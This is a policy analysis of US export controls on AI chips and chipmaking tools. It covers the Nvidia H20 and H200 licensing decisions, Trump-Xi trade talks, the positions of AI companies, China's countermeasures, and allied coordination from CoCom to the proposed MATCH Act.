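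In US export law, the exceptional measures that security claims justify are partly procedural. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before they can enforce it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can skip both steps for export controls. It did so for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on Nvidia's H200 chip, which took effect on the day of publication. BIS also exempted the rule from a presidential order on deregulation because "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security", even though the rule loosened the controls. BIS could use the faster procedure that came with the security label to relax controls as easily as to tighten them.

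### Biden and the largest possible lead

At his first press conference as president, in March 2021, Joe Biden described competition with China as a contest to prove that democracies still work better than autocracies. He was speaking to American voters and to allies, and no specific measure followed.

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a technology-policy audience in Washington that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had still recommended that approach in 2021. Sullivan argued that it was no longer enough for technologies as fundamental as advanced chips, in which the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued broad export controls on chips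 and chipmaking equipment.

The Cairo Review, which criticizes the controls, describes CSET as an early advocate of using chokepoints to slow China's AI. Former CSET staff then worked on the controls in the White House and the Commerce Department, and strongly influenced Sullivan. In the theory's terms, the audience that mattered was a fairly small group of officials and experts, many of whom already agreed.

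The goal of keeping as large a lead as possible gives officials no point at which to stop. Sullivan's other phrase, "small yard, high fence", was supposed to set a limit: the government would guard only a few technologies, but strictly. In April 2023 he said the measures covered a narrow slice of technology and denied that they were a blockade. But BIS extended the controls to more chips in 2023, and to more equipment and many more Chinese companies in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued a licensing system for advanced chips that covered most of the world.

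US export controls have expanded partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the latest limit, and the government revised the rules to cover them. They have also expanded because compute is dual-use. If almost any large quantity of it could help an army, a government has no obvious place to set the limit.

US officials used the contrast between democracy and autocracy to explain to the public why China was a rival, but that contrast had much less influence on who got chips. When BIS announced the October 2022 controls, it cited Chinese human rights abuses alongside weapons programmes. But Biden's National Security Strategy of the same month also welcomed non-democracies that supported a rules-based international system, and the 18 countries his administration exempted from chip licensing in 2025 were chiefly security and supply-chain partners.

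### Trump and dominance

Donald Trump's administration replaced this language with talk of winning. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan treats allies largely as customers for complete packages of American hardware, models and software. It also treats them as suppliers that should copy American controls, and it proposes using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against those that sell China what the United States will not. It mentions American values, particularly free speech, and calls for testing Chinese models for censorship, but it does not require buyers of American AI to be democracies.

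Policy changed less than the language did. The administration withdrew Biden's worldwide licensing system in May 2025, made exporting AI a goal in itself, and began to allow sales of older chips to China. It kept the Entity List, the controls on chipmaking equipment and the ban on selling China the newest chips. Trump's approval of H200 sales excluded Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). For finished chips, the United States has returned to something like the approach Sullivan rejected, which lets China buy products a generation or so behind.

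The administration also later restored some of the worldwide licensing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason, and being a democracy did not exempt Brazil.

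### The H20 ban and its reversal

Export licences for China are a good test of the rhetoric, because in each case the government described a threat and then had to decide whether to act on it.

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with the Biden administration's export limits, and that administration allowed Nvidia to sell it. The Trump administration was at first stricter. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer. The H20 calculates more slowly than Nvidia's other chips but exchanges data quickly with memory and other chips, which is useful in supercomputers, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Mobile World Live reported that the government told Nvidia the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

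The halt on Nvidia's H20 chip sales to China lasted about three months. In July the Trump administration said it would let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement with China on rare earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. The Commerce Department had begun issuing licences a few days earlier, according to DW. Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) reports that Trump had asked for 20% and called the H20 "obsolete".

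The administration never explained whether the supercomputer risk remained. *Nvidia, AMD Forced to Pay US 15% of China AI Chip Sales* quotes Geoff Gertz of CNAS, who argued that the H20 should not be sold at any price if it endangered national security, and that there was no reason to charge if it didn't. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, accused the administration of using export controls as bargaining chips. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute compared giving up security for revenue to cutting the defence budget.

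American manufacturers, including arms makers, need Chinese magnets, so trading an older chip for them could itself serve national security. Lutnick argued that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Either argument could be right, but neither resolves the concern that the government raised in April. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark insulting and discouraged companies from buying the H20.

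### The H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government cited national security when it restricted sales to China of a chip weaker than Nvidia's H200. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 itself to approved Chinese customers. He said the conditions would "allow for continued strong national security", according to The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025), and promised benefits for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) went further and described the sales as a way "to strengthen national security".

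Under the rule of 15 January 2026, an exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order. It may ship to China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who rents the chips remotely. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The first two conditions mainly protect American buyers during a shortage, but the others would limit harm even if the chips did help China.

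Payment was harder to arrange because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The Congressional Research Service explains that the administration tried to avoid both bans by charging a 25% import tariff on the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and which enter the United States only for laboratory tests. The tariff relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department found that American dependence on foreign chips was such a threat, yet the tariff exempts most or all of the chips that stay in the country. A court might conclude that the tariff is in fact a tax on exports, but it may never hear the case, because a company that sued and won could lose its licences.

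| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | July 2025, with licences from August | December 2025, with a rule from 15 January 2026 |
| Government's share | 15% of revenue | 25% import tariff |
| Legal form | No published regulation by late August 2025 | BIS rule and presidential proclamation |
| First results | No shipments in the quarter Nvidia reported in August 2025 | No sales by 24 February 2026 |

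Neither permission led to quick sales. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*, reported that Chinese officials were pressing companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which they suspected might contain backdoors. Nvidia denied this. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) covers the same problem with the H200. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

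Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume.

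### Chips in the trade talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the first two meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade, a promise of better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence".

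Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on remote access to chips in third countries. It used the new vocabulary in the title of its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the trade talks with China, so his department was both negotiating with Beijing and drafting controls against it.

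The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. Trump told Xi that while they were both in charge "we are never going to have a problem", but they left the disputes over chips unsettled. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to make progress on. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits. Ten days later the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the government would tighten the controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

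The US government's rhetoric has not reliably predicted its export decisions. It issued a strict rule in November 2026 despite its warm language, and its stern language in April 2025 did not prevent a sale. Officials have nevertheless withheld the newest chips throughout, which suggests that they believed in the threat to some extent and that trade considerations have not moved this limit. Below that limit, the government weighs security against magnet supplies, revenue, farm exports and Nvidia's sales, and its decisions change within months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concluded that the moves of January 2026, when BIS opened the way for H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on cloud access, sent "mixed signals". This matters for a coalition because the United States asks allies to give up sales based on a threat assessment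 that it has itself set aside for a share of the proceeds.

### What companies want from the same words

American AI companies also appeal to democracy and national security, and they draw opposite conclusions about China.

Anthropic wants tighter export controls. At Davos in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a clear securitising claim when he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, because it competes with cheap Chinese models and, as a large buyer of scarce chips, gains when fewer go to other buyers. But its position has cost it money, because it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. According to the Cairo Review, Amodei warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. He has since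 come to think that losing the race would be worse.

Nvidia argued for years that selling to China was patriotic. It told the Associated Press in 2025 that American AI technology could become the world's standard "if we race", and that the United States must not lose AI as it had lost leadership in 5G telecommunications. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips will stay dependent on them, whereas a ban gives Huawei the market. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, 13% of its total, and Huang valued the opportunity there at $50 billion a year.

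The argument works only if Beijing accepts the dependence, and the H200s left in Hong Kong suggest that it won't. Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair said security was bringing "major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

OpenAI has used the language of democracy to expand abroad. In May 2025 it launched a programme to help countries build data centres on what it called democratic AI, which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. One of its first partners was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI needs sites, electricity, customers and capital, and an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund is one of its investors. A Gulf state using American AI may be better than one using Chinese AI, as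 OpenAI's defenders can argue, but on that argument "democratic" describes where the technology comes from and is little guide to how the customer governs. OpenAI has also invoked the AI race with China at home. In March 2025 it told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not train on copyrighted works.

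The companies' commercial interests do not make their arguments wrong, and because those interests differ, they cannot all be distorting policy in the same way. But each company argues on national security grounds for the policy that suits its business, and none has given up much for its position, except that Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers.

### Research on the race narrative

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Such talk could make caution look like weakness and make rivals less willing to talk to each other. This might matter because, in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more enmity between the teams leads the leading team to take more risks, unless it is far enough ahead to take full precautions without being overtaken.

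In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the public evidence did not show China's government racing to build superintelligence. Its plans and spending were directed mainly at using AI throughout the economy. At the time, many American executives and officials were describing a race with China to superintelligence, often as a reason to avoid regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that this story could come true if American talk and controls convinced Beijing that it had to reach superintelligence first. The Cairo Review likewise calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy.

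The argument is stronger about the Chinese state than about Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder has long said that the company's goal is general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as an aim in September 2025. The argument also largely fails to weaken the military case for controls, because an army can use AI without racing to superintelligence. The Cairo Review says China's leading AI developers have little or no connection with the military, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the Chinese military buying DeepSeek models. If the prophecy has been fulfilling itself since 2022, it is hard in 2026 to tell how much of China's effort is a reaction.

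Ordinary Americans may accept the story less fully than officials do. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so respondents did not treat them as opposites. The survey predates ChatGPT and the chip controls, and opinion may well have hardened since.

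### China's reply

China's official position is that the United States treats ordinary trade as a security threat. On 17 November 2026, its Commerce Ministry responded to the remote-access rule by accusing Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security" and "abused export controls", the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This accusation closely resembles the academic criticism of securitisation. The ministry also said the rule departed from the consensus that Xi and Trump had reached. That objection treats the controls as part of a bargain between leaders, whereas American officials present them as a matter of law and security.

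Beijing appeals to fairness when it addresses other countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. This position responds to the values-based alliance and appeals to governments that would fail a test of democracy or dislike being given one. At home, Beijing stresses self-reliance. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), also in the Global Times, quotes analysts who expect the loss of the H200 to speed up the move to Chinese chips. One of them, Xiang Ligang, admits that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last "for quite some time" and that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines.

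China also presents AI as a security matter. Jinghan Zeng argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government did this to mobilise local governments, companies, academics and the public behind its plans. In its statement of 17 November, the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests". By then, Beijing had spent more than a year discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips, partly on the grounds that the chips might not be safe.

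## How allies agree on export controls and keep to them

The United States can stop its own companies from selling to China by issuing a regulation. To stop sales of Dutch lithography machines or Japanese etching tools, it has to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to act or find a way to control their companies itself. It has used both methods since the Cold War, and in December 2026 Congress was considering a bill that combines them.

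### What an ally gives up

The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives two reasons why Congress wants allies to match American controls. If foreign firms sell the goods that the United States refuses to sell, which is called backfill, the controls achieve little, and American exporters lose customers to those firms. Both are good reasons for the United States, but an ally may see things differently.

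Suppose an ally's firms earn 4 billion a year from selling chipmaking tools to China, and nobody else makes such tools. Stopping the sales would give the whole coalition extra security worth 10 billion a year, but the ally's share would be worth only 1 billion. Joining the controls would therefore cost the ally 3 billion a year, so it would keep selling unless it were compensated or pressured. The coalition as a whole would be 6 billion a year better off with the controls, so the country that gains most, presumably the United States, could afford to pay the ally 3 billion. It could also threaten the ally with a loss of more than 3 billion.

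Suppose a second allied country also earns 4 billion from the same tools, and either country could take over the other's customers. The table shows the first ally's yearly result in billions.

| First ally's choice | Second ally stops selling | Second ally keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| Stops selling | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps selling | 8 | 4 |

The first ally does better by selling, whatever the second one does. If the second ally stops, getting the first to stop too takes a payment of 7 billion, because the first could otherwise have the whole market. If there is only one supplier, a single agreement costing 3 billion cuts China off completely, because no other country can replace the lost supply.

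Trust alone would not solve the problem, because two allies that kept their word would get 1 billion each instead of the 4 billion each would get from open competition. But suppose each valued the security at 5 billion. Both would then prefer a pact, but either might still cheat, since a country that secretly kept selling could earn 8 billion. Allies who take a threat very seriously therefore mainly need ways to catch cheats, while those who take it less seriously need payment or pressure to cooperate. Shared values could help by making governments value security more. A government that fears what Beijing would do with advanced AI should accept a larger loss to prevent it.

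ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. It also dominates immersion DUV lithography, which projects light through a film of water, but Nikon competes with it there. If only the United States or only Japan restricted exports of etching tools, much of the business would move to the other country.

### CoCom

The members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) took their common threat seriously. The United States and its allies set up the committee in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO decided in the early 1950s to rely on superior technology, which committed it to controlling exports of that technology. A French or Norwegian government that allowed such exports therefore weakened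 its own defence.

CoCom had no treaty, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* calls it a gentlemen's understanding that let any member veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc. The United States used this veto most often. The members also had to agree unanimously on the lists of banned goods, which is why UTS (2023), an Australian university, considers CoCom "authentically multilateral". Each country enforced the lists under its own laws. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States controlled re-exports, in which a foreign buyer resells the goods to a third country.

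The United States could compensate its allies and put pressure on them. It was helping to pay for Western Europe's recovery, and in 1951 Congress threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. It was the only supplier of some strategic goods, so it could restrict those without anyone's agreement. CoCom, the committee through which the allies coordinated their export controls, did not require its members to be democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship until 1974, and a military junta ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974.

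The best-known breach of the controls became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, had supplied the computers and software, and one of Japan's largest trading houses had brokered the deal. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* gives conflicting accounts of how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of another firm involved tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom.

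According to Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, the investigations showed that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets. Few NATO members seemed to be enforcing their own laws properly. All of these governments had agreed to the controls, and most were democracies facing the same enemy, but each left enforcement to officials who also had to consider exporters' interests.

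The United States put pressure on the companies. It declined to renew a Toshiba subsidiary's distribution licence and audited Toshiba's internal controls, according to a government paper in the files of the CIA (1987). In August 1988 a new trade law added penalties for foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules, though Congress had weakened the sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg. The pressure had some effect. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies found Japan committed to much more rigorous enforcement than ever before.

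*The Return of Export Controls* explains that the 1988 law also created a process for removing many American controls that CoCom partners had declined to match, so American firms could increasingly sell those products too. The new penalties applied to companies that broke rules their own governments had accepted.

CoCom lasted until 1994, and writers still disagree about whether it succeeded. ChinaTalk concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though it acknowledges that officials complained about poor enforcement throughout. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) argues that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. It also found that the controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The invented example suggests a reason. If governments control the most dangerous goods first, exporters lose more sales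 with each later addition, and security improves less.

The two verdicts are partly about different things. The Soviet Union got some important machines, but having to smuggle them made catching up slower and more expensive. Scarcity may matter more for AI than it did for submarines, because a few milling machines can make propellers for a whole fleet, whereas companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips.

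### Wassenaar and the lists that followed

In November 1993 CoCom's members agreed to replace it with a body less tied to the Cold War. After five rounds of talks near The Hague, the Wassenaar Arrangement began in July 1996. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods and is not directed at any particular country. It now has 42 members, including Russia but not China.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of goods to control and change them only by consensus. Each member decides for itself whether to license a particular sale. Members exchange information about some sales and refusals, but unlike CoCom's members, they cannot veto each other's exports. Exporters in many countries therefore have similar lists to check, but one member may still approve a sale that another has refused.

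Consensus also lets Russia block additions to the lists. This became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and other members began using export controls against it. From 2024, several countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, adopted national controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools. In September 2024 BIS added similar controls and let exporters send many of the items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. Easier access to American goods was a modest reward for joining.

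These parallel controls need no vote, so a hostile member cannot block them. But each country can move at its own speed, interpret the rules its own way and quietly approve more licences than its partners would like.

### The 2023 agreement on chipmaking tools

The agreement that matters most to AI chips has only three parties, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They reached an understanding on chipmaking tools in January 2023, three months after the United States imposed its broad chip controls. They published no text and created no committee to review one another's licences.

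In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. The rules formally apply to every destination, which let Japan join the controls without naming China. The Netherlands already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, and it now required licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines. Van Gerven (2026) explains in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that ASML could still sell less advanced immersion machines more freely.

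The United States often tightened its own rules first and gave the other two time to follow, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Chinese factories can use that time to stockpile tools. The allies also did not fully match the American rules. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors complain that American restrictions on tools are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". This is a complaint about backfill, in which allied companies make the sales that American companies cannot.

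The agreement kept the best machines out of China, but Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* reports that China still accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, two years later. The Dutch government considered this a reasonable compromise, while American supporters of stricter controls saw a gap, because Chinese manufacturers can make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines.

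### The human-rights code

The most openly values-based attempt at joint export controls began in December 2021, when the Biden administration announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at its first Summit for Democracy. The participants produced a code of conduct for the second summit, in March 2023. It covers goods and technology, such as surveillance equipment, that could be used for serious human-rights abuses. Governments that sign commit to better integrating human-rights criteria into their export controls, but the code is voluntary.

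The White House listed 21 governments besides the United States that had endorsed the export code, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, three of the countries that matter most to the chip supply chain. Many other governments that had publicly committed to digital rights were missing. The Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes internet freedom, had drafted principles on how governments should use surveillance technology, but only 15 of its 36 members were on the list. Italy, Spain and Sweden were among those missing. One possible reason is that the export code, unlike the surveillance principles, could require countries to give up sales.

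The code leaves each government to decide what to control and which licences to refuse. The United States changed its rules in the same week as the summit, when BIS made explicit that it could put foreign organisations on the Entity List to protect human rights. Elsewhere, a change in licensing would be hard to attribute to the code. EU countries, for example, had been legally required since 2021 to consider human rights when licensing surveillance exports.

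Signing the code also did not settle disputes about chips. The Dutch government can agree with Washington that exports should not help a state repress its people and still disagree about whether ASML should sell an immersion lithography machine to a Chinese chipmaker. Their shared values do not determine how great the risk is, what loss is acceptable or which government decides.

### From consent to compulsion

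In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a form of power they called "weaponized interdependence". Banks, internet companies and manufacturers often depend on global networks with a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut its rivals off. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Farrell and Newman's later description of Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web".

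Chipmaking tools give the United States this kind of power over its allies as well as its rivals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, says that five companies make the vast majority of advanced equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. He considers it impossible to design American technology out of the advanced supply chain. He and his colleagues therefore extended the foreign direct product rule, which the first Trump administration had used against Huawei, to certain types of chip for all of China.

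The rule changes the ally's calculation. If, in the invented example, losing access to American parts, software and customers would cost the ally 10 billion a year, it would give up its 4 billion of Chinese sales without compensation, however little it valued the security. Its government would not have to agree, because the United States would be threatening the companies directly.

The United States has often refrained from applying its export controls to allies' foreign-made products, to give those allies a reason to cooperate. When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied the rule could in theory be fined, have its assets seized and lose access to American technology.

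The threat is least convincing against ASML, the most important supplier, because TSMC and Intel need its machines to make chips for American companies. A real attempt to cripple ASML would therefore hurt the American AI industry. Washington can damage ASML in smaller ways, and ASML has strong reason to avoid testing how far it would go. But as a sole supplier, ASML can also hurt the United States, which gives the Dutch government more room to bargain than the country's size would suggest.

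### The MATCH Act

Many in Congress have lost patience with the allies' pace. On 2 April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to anywhere in China, named five Chinese chip companies for restrictions and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on 22 April, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records.

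Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the bill's drafters dropped some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected. They kept the countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines.

The text that Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the annual defence bill shows how persuasion was supposed to turn into compulsion:

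1. Officials would have 90 days to identify the chokepoint tools and the Chinese factories making advanced chips.
2. They would start talks at once to get allies to control those tools throughout China, presume denial for sales to those factories and require licences for servicing.
3. After 240 days they would either certify that every allied supplier had complied or give Congress a list of those that had not.
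4. The Commerce Department would then extend American controls to equipment from the countries on the list. It could delay once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps to comply.

The amendment defined very broadly which goods the United States could control. A foreign machine would qualify if it had any controlled American content, or if it contained a chip presumed to have been made with American technology or equipment. Since most chip factories use American tools and lithography machines contain many electronics, few advanced machines would fall outside this definition.

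Servicing matters because ASML has already sold China many machines, which need spare parts and maintenance. A ban on new sales stops a Chinese factory from expanding, while a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what it can already make.

Under the amendment, the United States could lift its own controls on an ally's exports if the ally adopted matching ones. If the ally later weakened its rules or granted licences too freely, officials would have 60 days to reimpose the US controls. CoCom never had such a response to lax enforcement. But the amendment offered allies no money and only asked officials to report on what further incentives might be needed.

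The amendment defined an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes the chokepoint tools and is not a country of concern, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Such a country counted as an ally whether or not it was a democracy, because it made tools whose exports the United States wanted to control.

The MATCH Act's prospects improved in the autumn. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, writes that the bill had looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore weakened Jensen Huang, who had argued for looser controls. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support on 3 December for adding the Act and other chip measures to the defence bill.

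The Dutch government has publicly opposed the US MATCH Act. In November it described the bill's reach as unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" while standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill. The Dutch government maintains that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise wants allies to agree on controls through consultation.

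On 8 December the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee published a negotiated defence bill that includes a version of the MATCH Act. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue rules, and would extend American controls to equipment from allies that had not adopted similar controls. The listed equipment includes ASML's immersion machines and advanced bonding tools, which join chips together. McGuire told Reuters that the equipment controls were weaker than in the original bill. The defence bill still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature.

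The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies headquartered elsewhere, so Samsung and SK Hynix will probably be able to keep equipping theirs. South Korea got relief for its main interest in China, but the Netherlands did not get it for ASML's sales to Chinese chipmakers. The exemption is a form of compensation that Congress could offer the Korean companies without reopening ASML's sales.

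Even if the bill passes, Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively to apply it. Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping and might not enforce the toughest parts. ASML would still have to plan for a stricter president. This discretion also gives the Dutch government less reason to agree to a voluntary deal, since Washington could demand that ASML give up sales and later trade the controls away in talks with Beijing.

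### How China raises the price

China can punish countries that join the controls. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules on immersion machines, China announced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. China produces almost all the world's gallium. In December 2024, a day after the United States expanded its chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers.

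China's rare-earth controls of 2025 affected far more companies. China imposed them in response to American trade measures but made sure they also caught European firms, according to Reiners. In October 2025 it also claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This closely resembled the foreign direct product rule, with minerals in place of chip technology. China suspended the October rules the following month as part of a truce with the United States.

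The dispute over Nexperia showed that China can use common products, not only rare materials, as leverage. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and household goods. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company because it feared that production and knowledge would leave Europe. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers warned that they would run out of chips, and some cut production. In November, after talks with Beijing and after some exports had resumed, the Dutch government suspended its order.

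The Nexperia dispute was over control of a company rather than export controls on tools, but other allies could see what happened. In the invented example, retaliation adds 2 billion a year to the cost of joining, raising it from 3 billion to 5 billion. Beijing can also choose who bears the losses. The carmakers that ran short of Nexperia's chips had no part in the dispute, and their complaints reached governments quickly. If the United States forces ASML to stop servicing Chinese machines, Reiners thinks Beijing might punish the Netherlands to deter others.

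Allies could reduce the risk from Chinese coercion by sharing supplies or retaliating together. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) finds that they have usually tolerated it and coordinated defensively, including through joint projects on critical minerals. Pax Silica has a similar purpose, but new mines and processing plants take years to build.

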